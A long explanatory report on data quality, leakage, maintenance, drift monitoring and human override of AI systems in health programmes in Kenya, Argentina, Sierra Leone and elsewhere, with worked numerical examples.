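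Population figures matter because many models use rates. A district with 600 cases and a projected population of 30,000 has 20 cases per 1,000 people. If 10,000 displaced people have arrived since the projection, the true rate is 15 per 1,000, and the model overstates the district's risk. Impossible results often reveal such errors. If a district reports vaccinating 115% of its infants, either the vaccination count is too high or the estimated number of infants is too low.

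Errors in how staff apply definitions are harder to spot. In Ghana, the stillbirth rate in DHIS2 was between 5 and 12.5 times the newborn death rate. *Data quality assessment of maternal and newborn indicators* (2026) suggests that hospitals may be confusing the two kinds of death. If the ministry trained hospital staff to tell them apart, recorded newborn deaths could jump within a month even though no more babies were dying, and a model would flag the increase as a crisis. A sudden change in the numbers from many clinics at once is the usual sign that a form or instruction has changed. If the ministry keeps a dated list of such changes, the analyst can check whether one of them explains the jump.

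Usually nobody watches the last transfer, from DHIS2 to the input table. The program may stop halfway, copy the same month twice or put a figure in the wrong column. After each transfer, somebody should compare the number of clinics, the total number of cases and the latest month in DHIS2 with those in the input table. If DHIS2 has 200 clinics and the input table has 180, the transfer failed, even if the forecast looks plausible. Totals can match by accident, so it helps to follow a few individual figures all the way to the input table, such as the 50 from June.

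Late reports cause an error that these comparisons don't reveal. If the program copies June's figures on 5 July and a fifth of the clinics report after that date, DHIS2 and the input table match, but both are too low. The model learned from older months with complete reports, so the newest month tends to look like a decline. An analyst can find this error by saving the first copy of each month's figures and comparing it with that month's figures in DHIS2 three months later.

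### When clinics stop reporting

Missing reports deserve a closer look because they can make cases appear to fall, and the obvious correction can fail. Suppose 20 clinics in a district each report 50 malaria cases in June, for a total of 1,000. In July, five send no report and the other 15 again report 50 each, so the district total falls to 750. The drop comes entirely from the missing reports, but a model that uses only the total will predict lower demand for medicine.

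The usual correction divides the reported total by the share of clinics that reported:

750 ÷ 0.75 = 1,000 cases.

This looks like a repair, and sometimes it is. It assumes that the silent clinics had as many cases, on average, as the clinics that reported. If the five failed to report because their internet provider had a fault, that is reasonable. But perhaps they failed to report because an outbreak left the nurses no time for paperwork, and each of them had 100 cases. The true total is then

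750 + (5 × 100) = 1,250 cases.

The correction misses 250 cases, because the five silent clinics averaged 100 cases each and the reporting clinics averaged 50: 5 × (100 − 50) = 250. The analyst cannot calculate this error from DHIS2, even with better software, because DHIS2 does not contain the silent clinics' average.

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. These gaps can affect a forecasting model both when it is used and when it is trained. In July, the model receives figures that are too low and recommends too little medicine for the clinics that need the most. And if clinics have failed to report during outbreaks for years, the training data contain many outbreak months with low totals. The model may then learn that heavy rain, which breeds mosquitoes, comes before a fall in malaria. Testing it on other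 months from the same records would seem to confirm this, because those months have the same gaps.

Studies in Nigeria and Kenya give good reason to expect gaps of this kind. In Nigeria, Konaté-Touré and colleagues found that busier clinics reported less accurately. In Kenya, the share of lower-level health facilities that reported maternal and newborn data fell from 81% to 54% in five years, according to *Data quality assessment of maternal and newborn indicators*. If the facilities that stopped reporting were typical, the births that lower-level facilities report to DHIS2 would fall by a third even if the actual number of births stayed the same. If they were mainly small and remote, a model using the data would also overestimate the share of women who give birth in well-equipped facilities.

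Complete reporting does not guarantee accurate data either. Nearly all of Tanzania's facilities report, yet its DHIS2 figures for newborn deaths differ from United Nations estimates. Across the five countries in the same study, DHIS2 captured between 9% and 70% of expected maternal deaths. If a woman dies at home, her death may never enter a clinic's register, so reminding the clinic to report will not add it to the data.

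The analyst in the malaria example can first check that a blank means a missing report. DHIS2 lets a ministry choose whether to store zeros, and if the ministry doesn't store them, a clinic with no malaria cases looks the same as a clinic that sent no report. She can then phone the five clinics, or two of them if time is short, and ask for a rough count. Until they answer, she should give the forecast as a range. If the five clinics had 50 to 100 cases each, the district had 1,000 to 1,250, and the person who orders medicine can decide how much spare stock that range justifies.

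### Patients who never left care

Records of individual patients bring a different problem, because the event a model should predict may be recorded wrongly. HIV programmes, for example, want to know who is likely to stop treatment. A model learns this from past patients recorded as having left care, typically because they had not collected their medicine some weeks after it was due. Some of them did stop treatment, but others died, moved to a new clinic without telling the old one, or collected their medicine on a day when nobody updated the file.

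Suppose that a programme has 1,000 patients and lists 200 as having left. In fact, 100 stopped treatment, 60 moved to other clinics, and 40 still attend a clinic whose data clerk resigned and left forms unentered. Half of the model's examples of patients leaving are therefore false. The 60 may be mostly young adults who travel for work, and the 40 all attend the same clinic, so the model rates mobile young adults and that clinic's patients as high-risk. Health workers then visit people who are taking their medicine ahead of people who are about to stop, such as a patient who cannot afford the bus fare.

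A normal accuracy test will not expose this if it uses the same records. The model predicts that the clinic with the pile of forms will "lose" many patients, and its measured accuracy goes up because the records show the same losses.

Staff need to trace a random sample of the people listed as having left treatment, by phoning them, visiting them or searching other clinics' registers. If they trace 50 people and find that 25 are still on treatment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. That range is wide, but even at its lower end more than a third of the examples are false, which is reason enough not to train a model on them. Staff should also report how many people they could not find, since those who moved far away are the hardest to trace. Pharmacy and laboratory records offer a cheaper partial check. For example, they may show that a patient listed as having left in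 March had a routine HIV blood test in May, and so was still in care.

### Test data that the model has already seen

Developers can also misuse good data and make a poor model look accurate. They normally fit a model to one set of records, the training data, and measure its accuracy on another, the test data. Leakage means that the two sets overlap, so the test measures how well the model reproduces old cases instead of how well it predicts new ones. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses the term more broadly and lists eight types. In civil war prediction, several papers had reported that machine learning did far better than older statistical models, but this advantage disappeared once the leakage was corrected.

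A government programme in Argentina shows how easily officials can miss leakage. In 2017 the northern province of Salta announced an agreement with Microsoft to use AI against social problems, including teenage pregnancy. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) describes the source of the data, a survey of low-income neighbourhoods in the provincial capital that included 12,692 girls aged 10 to 19. In April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could name, five or six years in advance, a girl who was 86% "predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. The provincial ministry's technology coordinator said its precision was almost 90%. The developers claimed that 98.2% of predictions were correct, according to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database.

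Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires' Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) read a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), the text of a critique they first issued in 2018, reports what they found. Relatively few of the girls had been pregnant, so the developer had used SMOTE, a standard technique, to add artificial records that closely resembled those of the pregnant girls. This is acceptable in training data, but the developer added the records before randomly dividing the data into training and test sets, so many test records were near-copies of training records.

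An invented example shows the effect. A developer has records for 1,000 girls, of whom 100 have been pregnant. The developer adds eight near-copies of each of those 100 records, which makes 900 records of pregnancy and 900 of no pregnancy, and then sets aside a random fifth of all 1,800 as test data. About 180 of the test records show a pregnancy, and practically every one has a near-copy in the training data. Suppose the program has learned nothing about pregnancy and only compares records. It answers "pregnant" if a record closely matches a record of pregnancy in the training data, and "not pregnant" otherwise. As long as the girls' details are distinctive enough to tell them apart, it scores nearly 100% on this test. With 1,000 new girls, it finds no close matches, so it answers "not pregnant" every time and misses every pregnancy.

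LIAA argues that details such as age, neighbourhood, ethnicity and household size were distinctive enough for this to happen in Salta, and concludes that nobody can know the system's true accuracy. The developers could easily have avoided the problem by setting aside the test girls' records first and adding artificial records only to the training data.

It would not have saved the programme, though. The survey asked about present and past pregnancies and present living conditions. Predicting a pregnancy five years ahead requires data from five years before it, so at best a model could recognise girls who were or had been pregnant. The laboratory also doubted the answers, because families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them secretly, and some groups do so more than others. The missing pregnancies, like the missing cases from malaria clinics that did not report, are therefore not missing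 at random.

The critique holds only if the province really used the published method, as Luciana Ferrer, who co-wrote it, acknowledged in El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre politicas publicas* in May 2018. The government could have cleared this up. According to *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023), a later World Wide Web Foundation report asked the ministry to publish technical documentation and measure the system's effects, but the ministry did neither. The official replies that Pedace and colleagues record do not address the leakage. Officials said the province could lawfully store the data where it did, and one left the question of what help the girls would get to "the relevant areas" of government.

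The researchers in Buenos Aires had neither the survey data nor the software. They found the flaw by noticing that a public document described two steps in the wrong order, and at least one other reader reported a similar problem on the GitHub page. The ministry had far better access, but its officials presented the results as reliable. Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* (2021) says Salta lacked expertise in data processing and had handed the work to Microsoft. GenderIT's *Not My AI* (2022) lists three more Argentine provinces and a part of Colombia as users of the system, although Eticas Foundation had described them as still negotiating.

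Health ministries should expect more ordinary forms of the same mistake. If a patient has 12 visits in the records and a developer splits the visits at random, the same patient ends up in both the training and test data. The developer should keep all of a patient's visits in the same set, and preferably test the model on later months or on clinics left out of the training data. A programme manager who cannot read code can still ask the supplier whether any patient appears in both sets.

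### Which checks need a programmer?

An analyst can do many of these checks in a spreadsheet. Three years of monthly reports from 300 clinics come to 10,800 rows, which an ordinary laptop handles easily. Individual records are harder to check because a national programme can have millions of visits, but an Excel sheet holds only about one million rows. The same person may also appear under several spellings of their name.

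| Problem | What an analyst can do in a spreadsheet | What needs database or programming skills |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reports | Count the reports received against those expected, by district and month | Set up automatic alerts for silent clinics |
| Double counting | Compare a recount with the monthly form | Match patients across registers or clinics |
| Changed clinic lists | Look up each clinic code in last month's list | Recalculate past years for the new districts |
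| Wrong population figures | Flag coverage above 100% | Estimate the population around each clinic from maps |
| Changed definitions | Plot an indicator by month and look for steps | Search every indicator and clinic for steps |
| Failed transfers | Compare totals from DHIS2 with an export of the input table | Query the input table directly and repair the transfer program |
| Patients wrongly listed as having left | Draw a random sample and tally what tracing finds | Link HIV, pharmacy and laboratory records |
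| Leakage | Little, beyond comparing lists of patient codes if the supplier provides them | Search for near-copies and repeat the test with a clean division |

A ministry with a careful analyst but no programmer can do the checks in the middle column. But the analyst needs an export of the input table, which the supplier may control. Unless the contract gives the ministry a right to that export, she can check what is in DHIS2 but not what the model received.

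## What does it take to keep an AI system working after launch?

Kenya's HIV clinics have had an AI model in their electronic records since at least 2023. It estimates which patients are likely to interrupt their treatment, so that staff can offer them reminders, an earlier drug pick-up or a case manager. Across 1.12 million appointments from July to September 2024, the model rated half as high or medium risk, and that half included 84% of the interruptions (Nyagah, 2025, *Mitigation of HIV Treatment Interruption Using Machine Learning, Kenya*).

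A model that predicts well still needs upkeep. The model built for KenyaEMR, a patient record system, sometimes put a heavy load on the servers that hold the records, so its developers made a version that runs separately in Docker, a tool that isolates one program from others. KenyaHMIS's *Setup IIT ML Model on Docker* (2026) explains how to install it. Someone has to download the files, enter the database password, run a script with full administrator rights, read the log to see whether the model has started, and change several settings in the record system. A wrong setting can slow or disrupt the record system. KenyaEMR operates in more than 2,300 facilities, according to The Standard's *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities*. If each facility ran its own copy of the model, one update could require more than 2,300 installations.

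### The recurring jobs

| Job | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | System administrator | Store the time, software version, inputs and output of each use, and add the outcome later |
| Watch performance | Data analyst | Plot a few measures every month and investigate odd results |
| Test updates | Data analyst and system administrator | Run stored cases through the old and new versions before clinics receive the new one |
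| Restore the old version | System administrator, when the programme manager decides | Keep a working copy of the last version with its settings, and practise the switch |
| Manage access and backups | System administrator | Close the accounts of people who leave, and load a backup onto a spare computer to prove that it works |
| Report incidents | Clinic staff and district officers | Tell the programme manager, who informs the supplier and other districts |
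| Renew contracts | Programme manager | Budget for licences, hosting and support well before they expire |
| Run the service by hand | Clinic staff, with the district officer | Keep paper forms and rehearse using them |

Logs come first because several of the other jobs depend on them. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record with nine parts, including the model version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tried it on four systems, including a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when a patient's last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The predicted risk fell even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could take the falling score as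 good news when the model only lacked recent data. The team could see this only because the log contained the age of the inputs as well as the scores.

The same fault could easily occur in a clinic where laboratory results arrive late. However, there is little evidence that such logging suits poorer countries. The only pilot in a poorer country followed 15 tetanus patients at a specialist hospital in Vietnam.

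According to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, staff should reassess performance after changes to thresholds, data connections or the code that prepares the inputs, as well as after a model update, because any of these can alter what users see. As the comparisons of CAD versions showed, overall accuracy can stay the same while the scores shift. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have a version number, a named person who approves it, a record of what happened and a plan for restoring the previous version. KenyaHMIS's guide gives clear steps for installing the new version but none for returning to the old one, which can be difficult if the update has also changed the database.

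Going back to manual work also needs preparation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that switching off an AI system that directs urgent cases may remove a safeguard, so staff should check that the fallback works before release. PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service for mothers, receives thousands of messages each day, and if its software failed, somebody would have to pick out the urgent ones.

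### A control chart for drift

Drift can begin when the patients change, when a clinic replaces its X-ray machine or when someone starts sending the wrong type of data. It can also be temporary. Noori and colleagues found that a model that predicts missed appointments in New York became less accurate during storms and heat waves. Drift is not inevitable, however. One study found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly cautions against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

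The most direct way to detect drift is to repeat local validation, which is expensive. Between validations, an analyst can watch a figure the system already produces, such as the share of people it refers for testing. A control chart plots that share each month against an upper and a lower limit, and the analyst investigates any month that falls outside them. Factories have long used such charts, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, proposed using these methods for medical AI.

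University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula for the limits, where *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of people that month:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose a tuberculosis programme screens 1,000 people a month and its software usually refers 30% of them. One standard deviation is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The limits are three standard deviations (about 4.35 points) either side of 30%, or about 25.7% and 34.3%. If nothing has changed, about three months in 1,000 would fall outside them by chance.

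Then comes a month at 24%. The software has referred 240 people instead of about 300, and chance would produce a month that low less than once in 10,000 months. The analyst should start with the cheapest checks:

1. Recount. Did every site report, and do the numbers of people screened and referred cover the same days?
2. Look in the change log for a new software version, threshold or setting.
3. Run a fixed set of stored X-rays through the system. If the scores differ from last time, the software or its settings have changed, even if the log shows nothing.
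4. Compare referral rates by site and X-ray machine. A drop at one machine suggests a problem with its images.
5. Compare the ages, symptoms and home areas of the people screened with those of earlier months.
6. If the cause is still unclear, test sputum from a random sample of the people the software cleared.

If the stored X-rays show that an update has lowered the scores, the programme manager should have the old version restored. Staff should then run the month's X-rays through it and call back anyone it would have referred. If instead the people screened have changed, the software may be working properly, and lowering the threshold to get back to 30% would waste tests.

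The chart itself cannot distinguish between these causes. Suppose half of the people screened usually come from high-risk villages, where the software refers 40%, and half from other villages, where it refers 20%. Overall it refers 30%. If only a fifth come from high-risk villages the next month, the rate becomes

(0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 24%.

Nothing has changed except where the X-ray truck went. The opposite can happen too. Suppose an update lowers the two referral rates to 34% and 14%, in a month when 80% of people come from high-risk villages:

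(0.8 × 34%) + (0.2 × 14%) = 30%.

The chart looks normal, although the software now refers fewer people in both groups. Separate charts for the two groups would show the change.

The limits are wider when fewer people are screened. At a clinic that screens 50 people a month, they are 10.6% and 49.4%, so the referral rate could halve without crossing them. It is better to combine the data from the clinics in a district. Even a chart with 1,000 people a month can miss small changes. If the true rate fell to 27%, the chart would have only about a one-in-six chance of showing it in any given month. A cumulative-sum chart detects such changes better because it adds up small departures in the same direction.

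Very large numbers cause the opposite problem. In Nyagah's data, the share of Kenyan patients interrupting treatment rose from 2.2% in July 2024 to 6.1% in January 2025, then fell to 4.2% by June. The first three months averaged 3.16%, with about 374,000 appointments a month. At that volume, the formula gives limits less than 0.1 percentage points either side of the average, and 11 of the 12 months would fall outside them. An analyst with this much data should base the limits on how much the rate normally varies from month to month.

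Nyagah suggests that help for high-risk patients may have contributed to the fall in the rate after January. That is possible, but the model was already in use while the rate nearly tripled. The figures cannot separate the model's effect from changes in the patients, the follow-up or the records.

The analyst also has to choose a measure that changes when the system's performance does. In Nyagah's results, exactly a quarter of appointments were in the high-risk group. If the software always gives that label to the top quarter, the share it flags will stay at 25% however badly it performs. The share of flagged patients who interrupt treatment would be more informative.

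### When the supplier hosts the model

These checks are harder when the model runs on a supplier's computers abroad, as many LLM assistants do. The supplier may change or retire the model, and the ministry may see neither the change nor the logs. Without that information, the analyst cannot look up what happened when the chart shows an odd month.

Ministry staff can rerun a fixed set of test cases every week, asking an LLM each question several times because its answers vary. The ministry can also keep its own log. Noori and colleagues explain that a health system can record requests and answers without the supplier's help, at the gateway that connects its computers to the model. But the gateway cannot show which version of the model answered unless the supplier labels it. The ministry also has to protect the log, since it may contain patients' details.

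The contract has to cover the rest. The periods in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Risk | Useful contract term |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, the threshold or the preparation of data | 60 days' notice, early access for testing and a version number on every output |
| An update makes the results worse | A right to keep using the old version for six months |
| The supplier retires the model | 12 months' notice and help with moving to a replacement |
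| Staff cannot investigate an error | Ministry ownership of the logs, with a monthly export that includes the model's inputs |
| The supplier discovers a dangerous fault | A report to the ministry within 24 hours, even if the fault appeared in another country |
| The ministry wants to stop using all or part of the system | A right to suspend it without a penalty |
| The funder or contractor leaves | Administrator accounts in the ministry's name, a current copy of the data and settings, and six months of prepaid hosting |

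A small ministry may have little power to negotiate with a global company. If it has to accept standard terms, it can at least prefer a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version. Advance notice of an update helps only if an analyst has time to test the update before it arrives.

### What the 2025 aid cuts did

Who controls a server matters as much as where it is. Kenya's government managed the KenyaEMR medical records system, but a contractor funded by USAID, the US foreign aid agency, operated the server that hosted it. The system went offline after the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Data crisis following USAID's withdrawal*. In a letter of 28 March, civil society groups cited multiple reports of public clinics returning to manual registers.

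Kenya's Ministry of Health later confirmed a disruption, but a milder one. *Kenya Vertical Transmission Prevention Updates* (Awuor, Nyagah and colleagues, 2025) reports partial disruption to electronic records and monitoring staff after the stop-work order of February 2025, improvement by May and full recovery by September. Zambia also temporarily lost access to important health data systems, according to *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026).

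The evidence that the patient records failed is much stronger than the evidence that Kenya's national DHIS2 system, which holds the clinics' totals, failed too. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) stated on 1 April that DHIS2 had been down, but three days later UNAIDS attributed this claim to media reports. Meanwhile, DHIS2's developers at the University of Oslo had asked their partners around the world and reported in *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) that every national system was still online. The developers have an interest in showing that their software is resilient, but they also disclosed bad news, including that some core technical teams paid entirely by US agencies were on furlough.

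Surveys suggest that problems were widespread. In WHO's *The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (2025), about 55% of 106 WHO country offices reported some disruption to health information systems by early April, and another 14% expected it. Among the 65 offices that gave details, 45% reported disruption to routine health information systems and 32% to electronic records. These figures reflect the views of WHO staff rather than measurements of lost service. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries, of which 21% reported disruption to patient records and 33% reported staff shortages or layoffs. Most were urban and all belonged to a research network, so small rural clinics may have fared differently.

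Other warnings were forecasts, such as a Kenyan government assessment, quoted in Mwananchi's *US funding freeze derails Kenya tracking of disease outbreaks*, that the country might struggle to maintain and upgrade its systems without continued funding. The recovery by September suggests that the worst did not happen, at least in the systems Awuor and colleagues tracked. But they credit the recovery to partner support as well as national coordination, so it does not show that Kenya could maintain these systems alone.

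Evidence about the AI built on these systems is much weaker. Neither Nyagah nor Awuor and colleagues mention an outage of the treatment-interruption model, and KenyaHMIS was distributing a new version in early 2026. The model's design suggests that if the national data warehouse failed, a clinic with a working local system could still get risk scores. According to KenyaHMIS's *Using KenyaEMR Machine Learning* (2023), clinics can either fetch scores from the warehouse or generate them from their own records. A clinic that went back to paper would have neither up-to-date scores nor complete new records. Patients who collected their medicine during that time could later look as if they had stopped treatment.

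A working model may also be of little use if the people who act on its alerts have gone. A third of the clinics and programmes that Brazier and colleagues surveyed had stopped tracing patients, at least temporarily. At those sites, an accurate list of people about to stop treatment might not lead to any phone calls or visits. The ministry would also lose the tracing that shows whether patients recorded as having left care really did.

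The US funding freeze interrupted tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Stop TB Partnership's *Rapid assessment on the Impact of US Government Funding Freeze* lists suspended field operations for 26 portable X-ray systems and a stalled upgrade of the country's digital tuberculosis reports, but does not state whether the 26 systems used AI. *Fight against tuberculosis stalls in Bangladesh as U.S. cuts aid* (de Sam Lazaro and Lancaster, August 2025) showed a radiographer still using AI to score portable X-rays. A group of organisations led by BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, was continuing tuberculosis work with money from the government and other donors. Having several funders probably helped some of the work survive.

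Kenya responded by planning to bring home systems that USAID had helped build and host, as allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts* reported in June 2025. The Standard describes a newer arrangement that supports KenyaEMR with equipment from Amazon's cloud business, placed near the institutions that use it. This may make the records faster to access and keep them in the country, but Kenya still depends on a foreign company for the equipment. A ministry that hosts its own servers also needs staff who can repair them, and Powell and Badiee warn that local ownership can raise costs and reduce capacity.

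### Why pilots end

The usual explanation for why AI systems fail after launch is a lack of money for routine costs. Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings*, reviewed 44 studies and concluded that many pilots struggle once outside funding ends because they have no predictable budget or place in national plans. They also found a shortage of people who can manage and validate the tools. The funding explanation is plausible, but the review does not count how many pilots closed or compare them with those that survived. It also excluded programme reports, which are the most likely place for closures to be recorded.

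*From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, states that several AI tools for tuberculosis in East Africa shut down when donors stopped paying for subscriptions and data storage. Its main references are a 2023 study of computer-aided detection and two papers that model the effects of future funding cuts. Those models cannot show that any tool has already closed, and the article names none that did. Ministries should take the warning about subscriptions seriously without treating these shutdowns as established.

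A project in Bangladesh provides firmer evidence that work can stop before a government is ready to take over. Nazmul Huda led the USAID project, which aimed to prepare the government to manage and finance its own tuberculosis programme. He told de Sam Lazaro and Lancaster that the project closed before it could transfer its results to the government. An AI pilot that leaves the handover until its final months could also close before completing it.

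A ministry can reduce that risk by taking over some of the work while the project's engineers are still there. In the first year, a government administrator could install an update, restore a backup and return to the old version using only the written instructions, while an engineer watches and corrects the instructions. A second administrator should then repeat the exercise. In Kenya's case, installing the model requires the database password and administrator rights. If the only person who has them resigns, the model may keep running for months, but nobody can safely update it.

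## When should local knowledge overrule an AI recommendation?

Even a well-maintained AI system with accurate data can recommend the wrong thing if something has happened that its data do not show. Suppose a district has 100 packs of oral rehydration salts, a treatment for diarrhoea, to divide between a health centre and a village clinic. The system forecasts that the health centre will need 80 packs and the clinic 60. The health centre has 30 in stock and the clinic has none, so the health centre needs 50 more and the clinic needs 60. The system recommends 50 for each, which should leave the clinic 10 short.

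But the clinic has closed because its only nurse has left. If patients who need 40 packs travel to the health centre instead, it will need 120 packs and have only 80, while 50 go unused at the clinic. A district officer who knows about the closure can send all 100 packs to the health centre, which will then have enough for everyone.

### What local staff may know

Closures like this one affected the design of the medicine allocation system in Sierra Leone. *Behind the Paper*, by the first author of the study of that system, describes visits to small clinics that were often unreliable or closed, so patients who urgently needed care had to travel to larger ones. Her team had been unsure whether to favour rural clinics or to protect larger ones from running out of medicine, and the visits overturned some of its assumptions.

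When a road is blocked, the officer should change the route or the delivery date, not the quantity, because the people beyond it still need as much medicine as before. In 2025, delivery teams in two Sierra Leonean districts used canoes, ferries, motorbikes and off-road vehicles to reach 189 health units within five days at the height of the rainy season, according to Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone*.

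Religious festivals can change what treatment is safe. Many Muslims with diabetes fast during Ramadan and may need to change the timing or dose of their medicine. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared 276 chatbot answers with international guidelines and found that 30 (10.9%) were harmful or contradicted the guidelines. The share was higher in Arabic (13.8%) than in English (8.0%), but chance could explain the gap. A nurse who knows that the fast starts next week can ask about it when the patient has not thought to tell the chatbot.

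Patients' wording also causes difficulties. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a chatbot in India that screens people with breathing problems for an exercise programme. Its users often mixed Hindi and English, typed in Latin letters. One described their medicines only vaguely, where a health worker in the room could have asked to see the packet.

Some local knowledge consists of rules that apply to every case. *MATRI* (2026) reports that a maternal health assistant for India must never speculate about the sex of a fetus, which Indian law forbids clinics to reveal. A ministry should have the supplier build such a rule into the system and test it, because reviewers would otherwise have to catch every violation. Overrides are better suited to facts that are temporary or concern one place or patient.

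### Recording the reason

If nobody writes down why an officer changed a recommendation, the ministry cannot tell a well-founded override from a guess or a favour to a friend's clinic. A short record is enough. The record for the closed clinic might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and change | 50 packs each; changed to 100 for the health centre and none for the clinic |
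| Fact behind the change | The clinic has been closed since 3 June because its only nurse left |
| How the officer knows | Visited on 10 June |
| Why the system lacks this fact | DHIS2 still lists the clinic as open |
| When the change expires | When a new nurse starts, or at the next delivery |
| How to check it later | Count the packs left at the health centre and ask whether it turned anyone away |

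The fourth entry prevents double counting. Suppose an officer wants to cut an August delivery because heavy rain keeps patients at home. If the model has learned from several past Augusts, its forecast is probably already lower for that reason, and the officer would be subtracting the same patients twice. Adjusting for a bridge that collapsed last week would not double count, because no past data reflect the collapse.

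A ministry may not need new software to collect the reasons for overrides. The districts that Concern Worldwide describes already held daily coordination meetings and regular debriefs during deliveries, where an officer could ask for them. Community representatives also signed for the supplies that arrived, so an analyst can check the changes against those records. If several officers report closed clinics, the analyst should have the clinic list corrected so that nobody needs to make the same override next quarter.

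Staff treating patients need more freedom. A nurse may think a child looks very ill without being able to say why, even though the software gives a low risk score. She should refer the child first and write "looks worse than the readings" afterwards.

### When review improves accuracy

Reviewers correct some of an AI system's errors, but they also change some recommendations that were right. Review helps only if the benefit of the corrections is greater than the harm from the mistaken changes.

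Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right. Reviewers spoil a share *f* of these, so *p*(1 − *f*) stay right. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of them, which adds (1 − *p*)*c*. Altogether,

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose reviewers correct 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, they correct 50 answers and spoil 45, so accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If it is right in 980 cases, they correct only 10 and spoil 49, so accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%.

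Review raises accuracy only if it corrects more cases than it spoils, that is, if (1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*. With these reviewers, review stops helping once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. The last column of the table shows how rarely they would have to spoil right answers for review to help, if they still corrected half of the errors.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after review | Review helps if reviewers spoil less than |
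|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 12.5% of right answers |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 0.5% |

As models improve, reviewers who once helped can start to do harm even if they review the same way as before. They may also correct a smaller share of errors if the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Selective review can work better because an average accuracy of 98% can hide places where the AI does badly. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 recommendations concern places where something has just changed, such as a closed clinic, and that the AI is right in only 15 of those but in 965 of the other 970. If the same reviewers check only the 30, they correct seven or eight errors and spoil about one right answer. Overall accuracy rises to about 98.7%, instead of falling to 94.1% as it would if they checked all 1,000. Asking for a specific new fact before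 each override encourages reviewers to focus on cases where something has changed.

To estimate *c* and *f*, a ministry has to check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted as well as those they changed, because the accepted ones include the errors that reviewers missed. It also has to define "right" in advance. For a medicine delivery, "right" could mean that the clinic did not run out and had no more than a fifth of its stock left at the end of the quarter.

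The formula counts all errors equally, but sending a healthy child to hospital usually does much less harm than sending a dying child home. At 98% accuracy, the reviewers above spoil 4.9 correct answers for each wrong one they fix, so review is still worthwhile if the average fix prevents more than 4.9 times the harm that the average spoiled answer causes. A ministry could therefore let staff override the system freely when they want to be more cautious, and ask for a specific reason when they want to be less cautious. However, unnecessary referrals can fill beds that other patients need.

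Checking each recommendation separately can miss errors that have a common cause. If an outdated population figure makes the deliveries to 60 clinics too small, nurses who each look at one clinic's number may find nothing odd. An officer who notices the error can correct all 60, so somebody should look at the recommendations for the whole district together.

The formula also does not cover accountability. A clinic that receives too little medicine needs an official who can explain the decision and change it. This is a reason to give someone the authority to override the AI's recommendations even where routine review would lower accuracy, though it does not require that person to inspect every case.

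### What happened when Kenyan clinicians could ignore an LLM

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of these shares in practice. Kenyan doctors reviewed the records of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians at Penda Health's clinics had used AI Consult, an LLM assistant. At the time, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and its developers had not given it Kenyan guidelines.

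The doctors judged 99% of the answers to be fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). An answer can follow the guidelines and still be potentially harmful if it gives the standard treatment for the diagnosis in the notes but overlooks a more serious one. Agreement with guidelines is therefore not enough to show that an assistant is safe.

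Some of the assistant's mistakes came from missing local context. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also suggested tests that the clinics did not offer and drugs that were not on local lists.

Clinicians rejected 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, a *c* of about 42%. But in 362 visits they kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice from the assistant. If each of those visits counts as rejecting a good recommendation, the clinicians rejected more than seven good recommendations for every harmful one.

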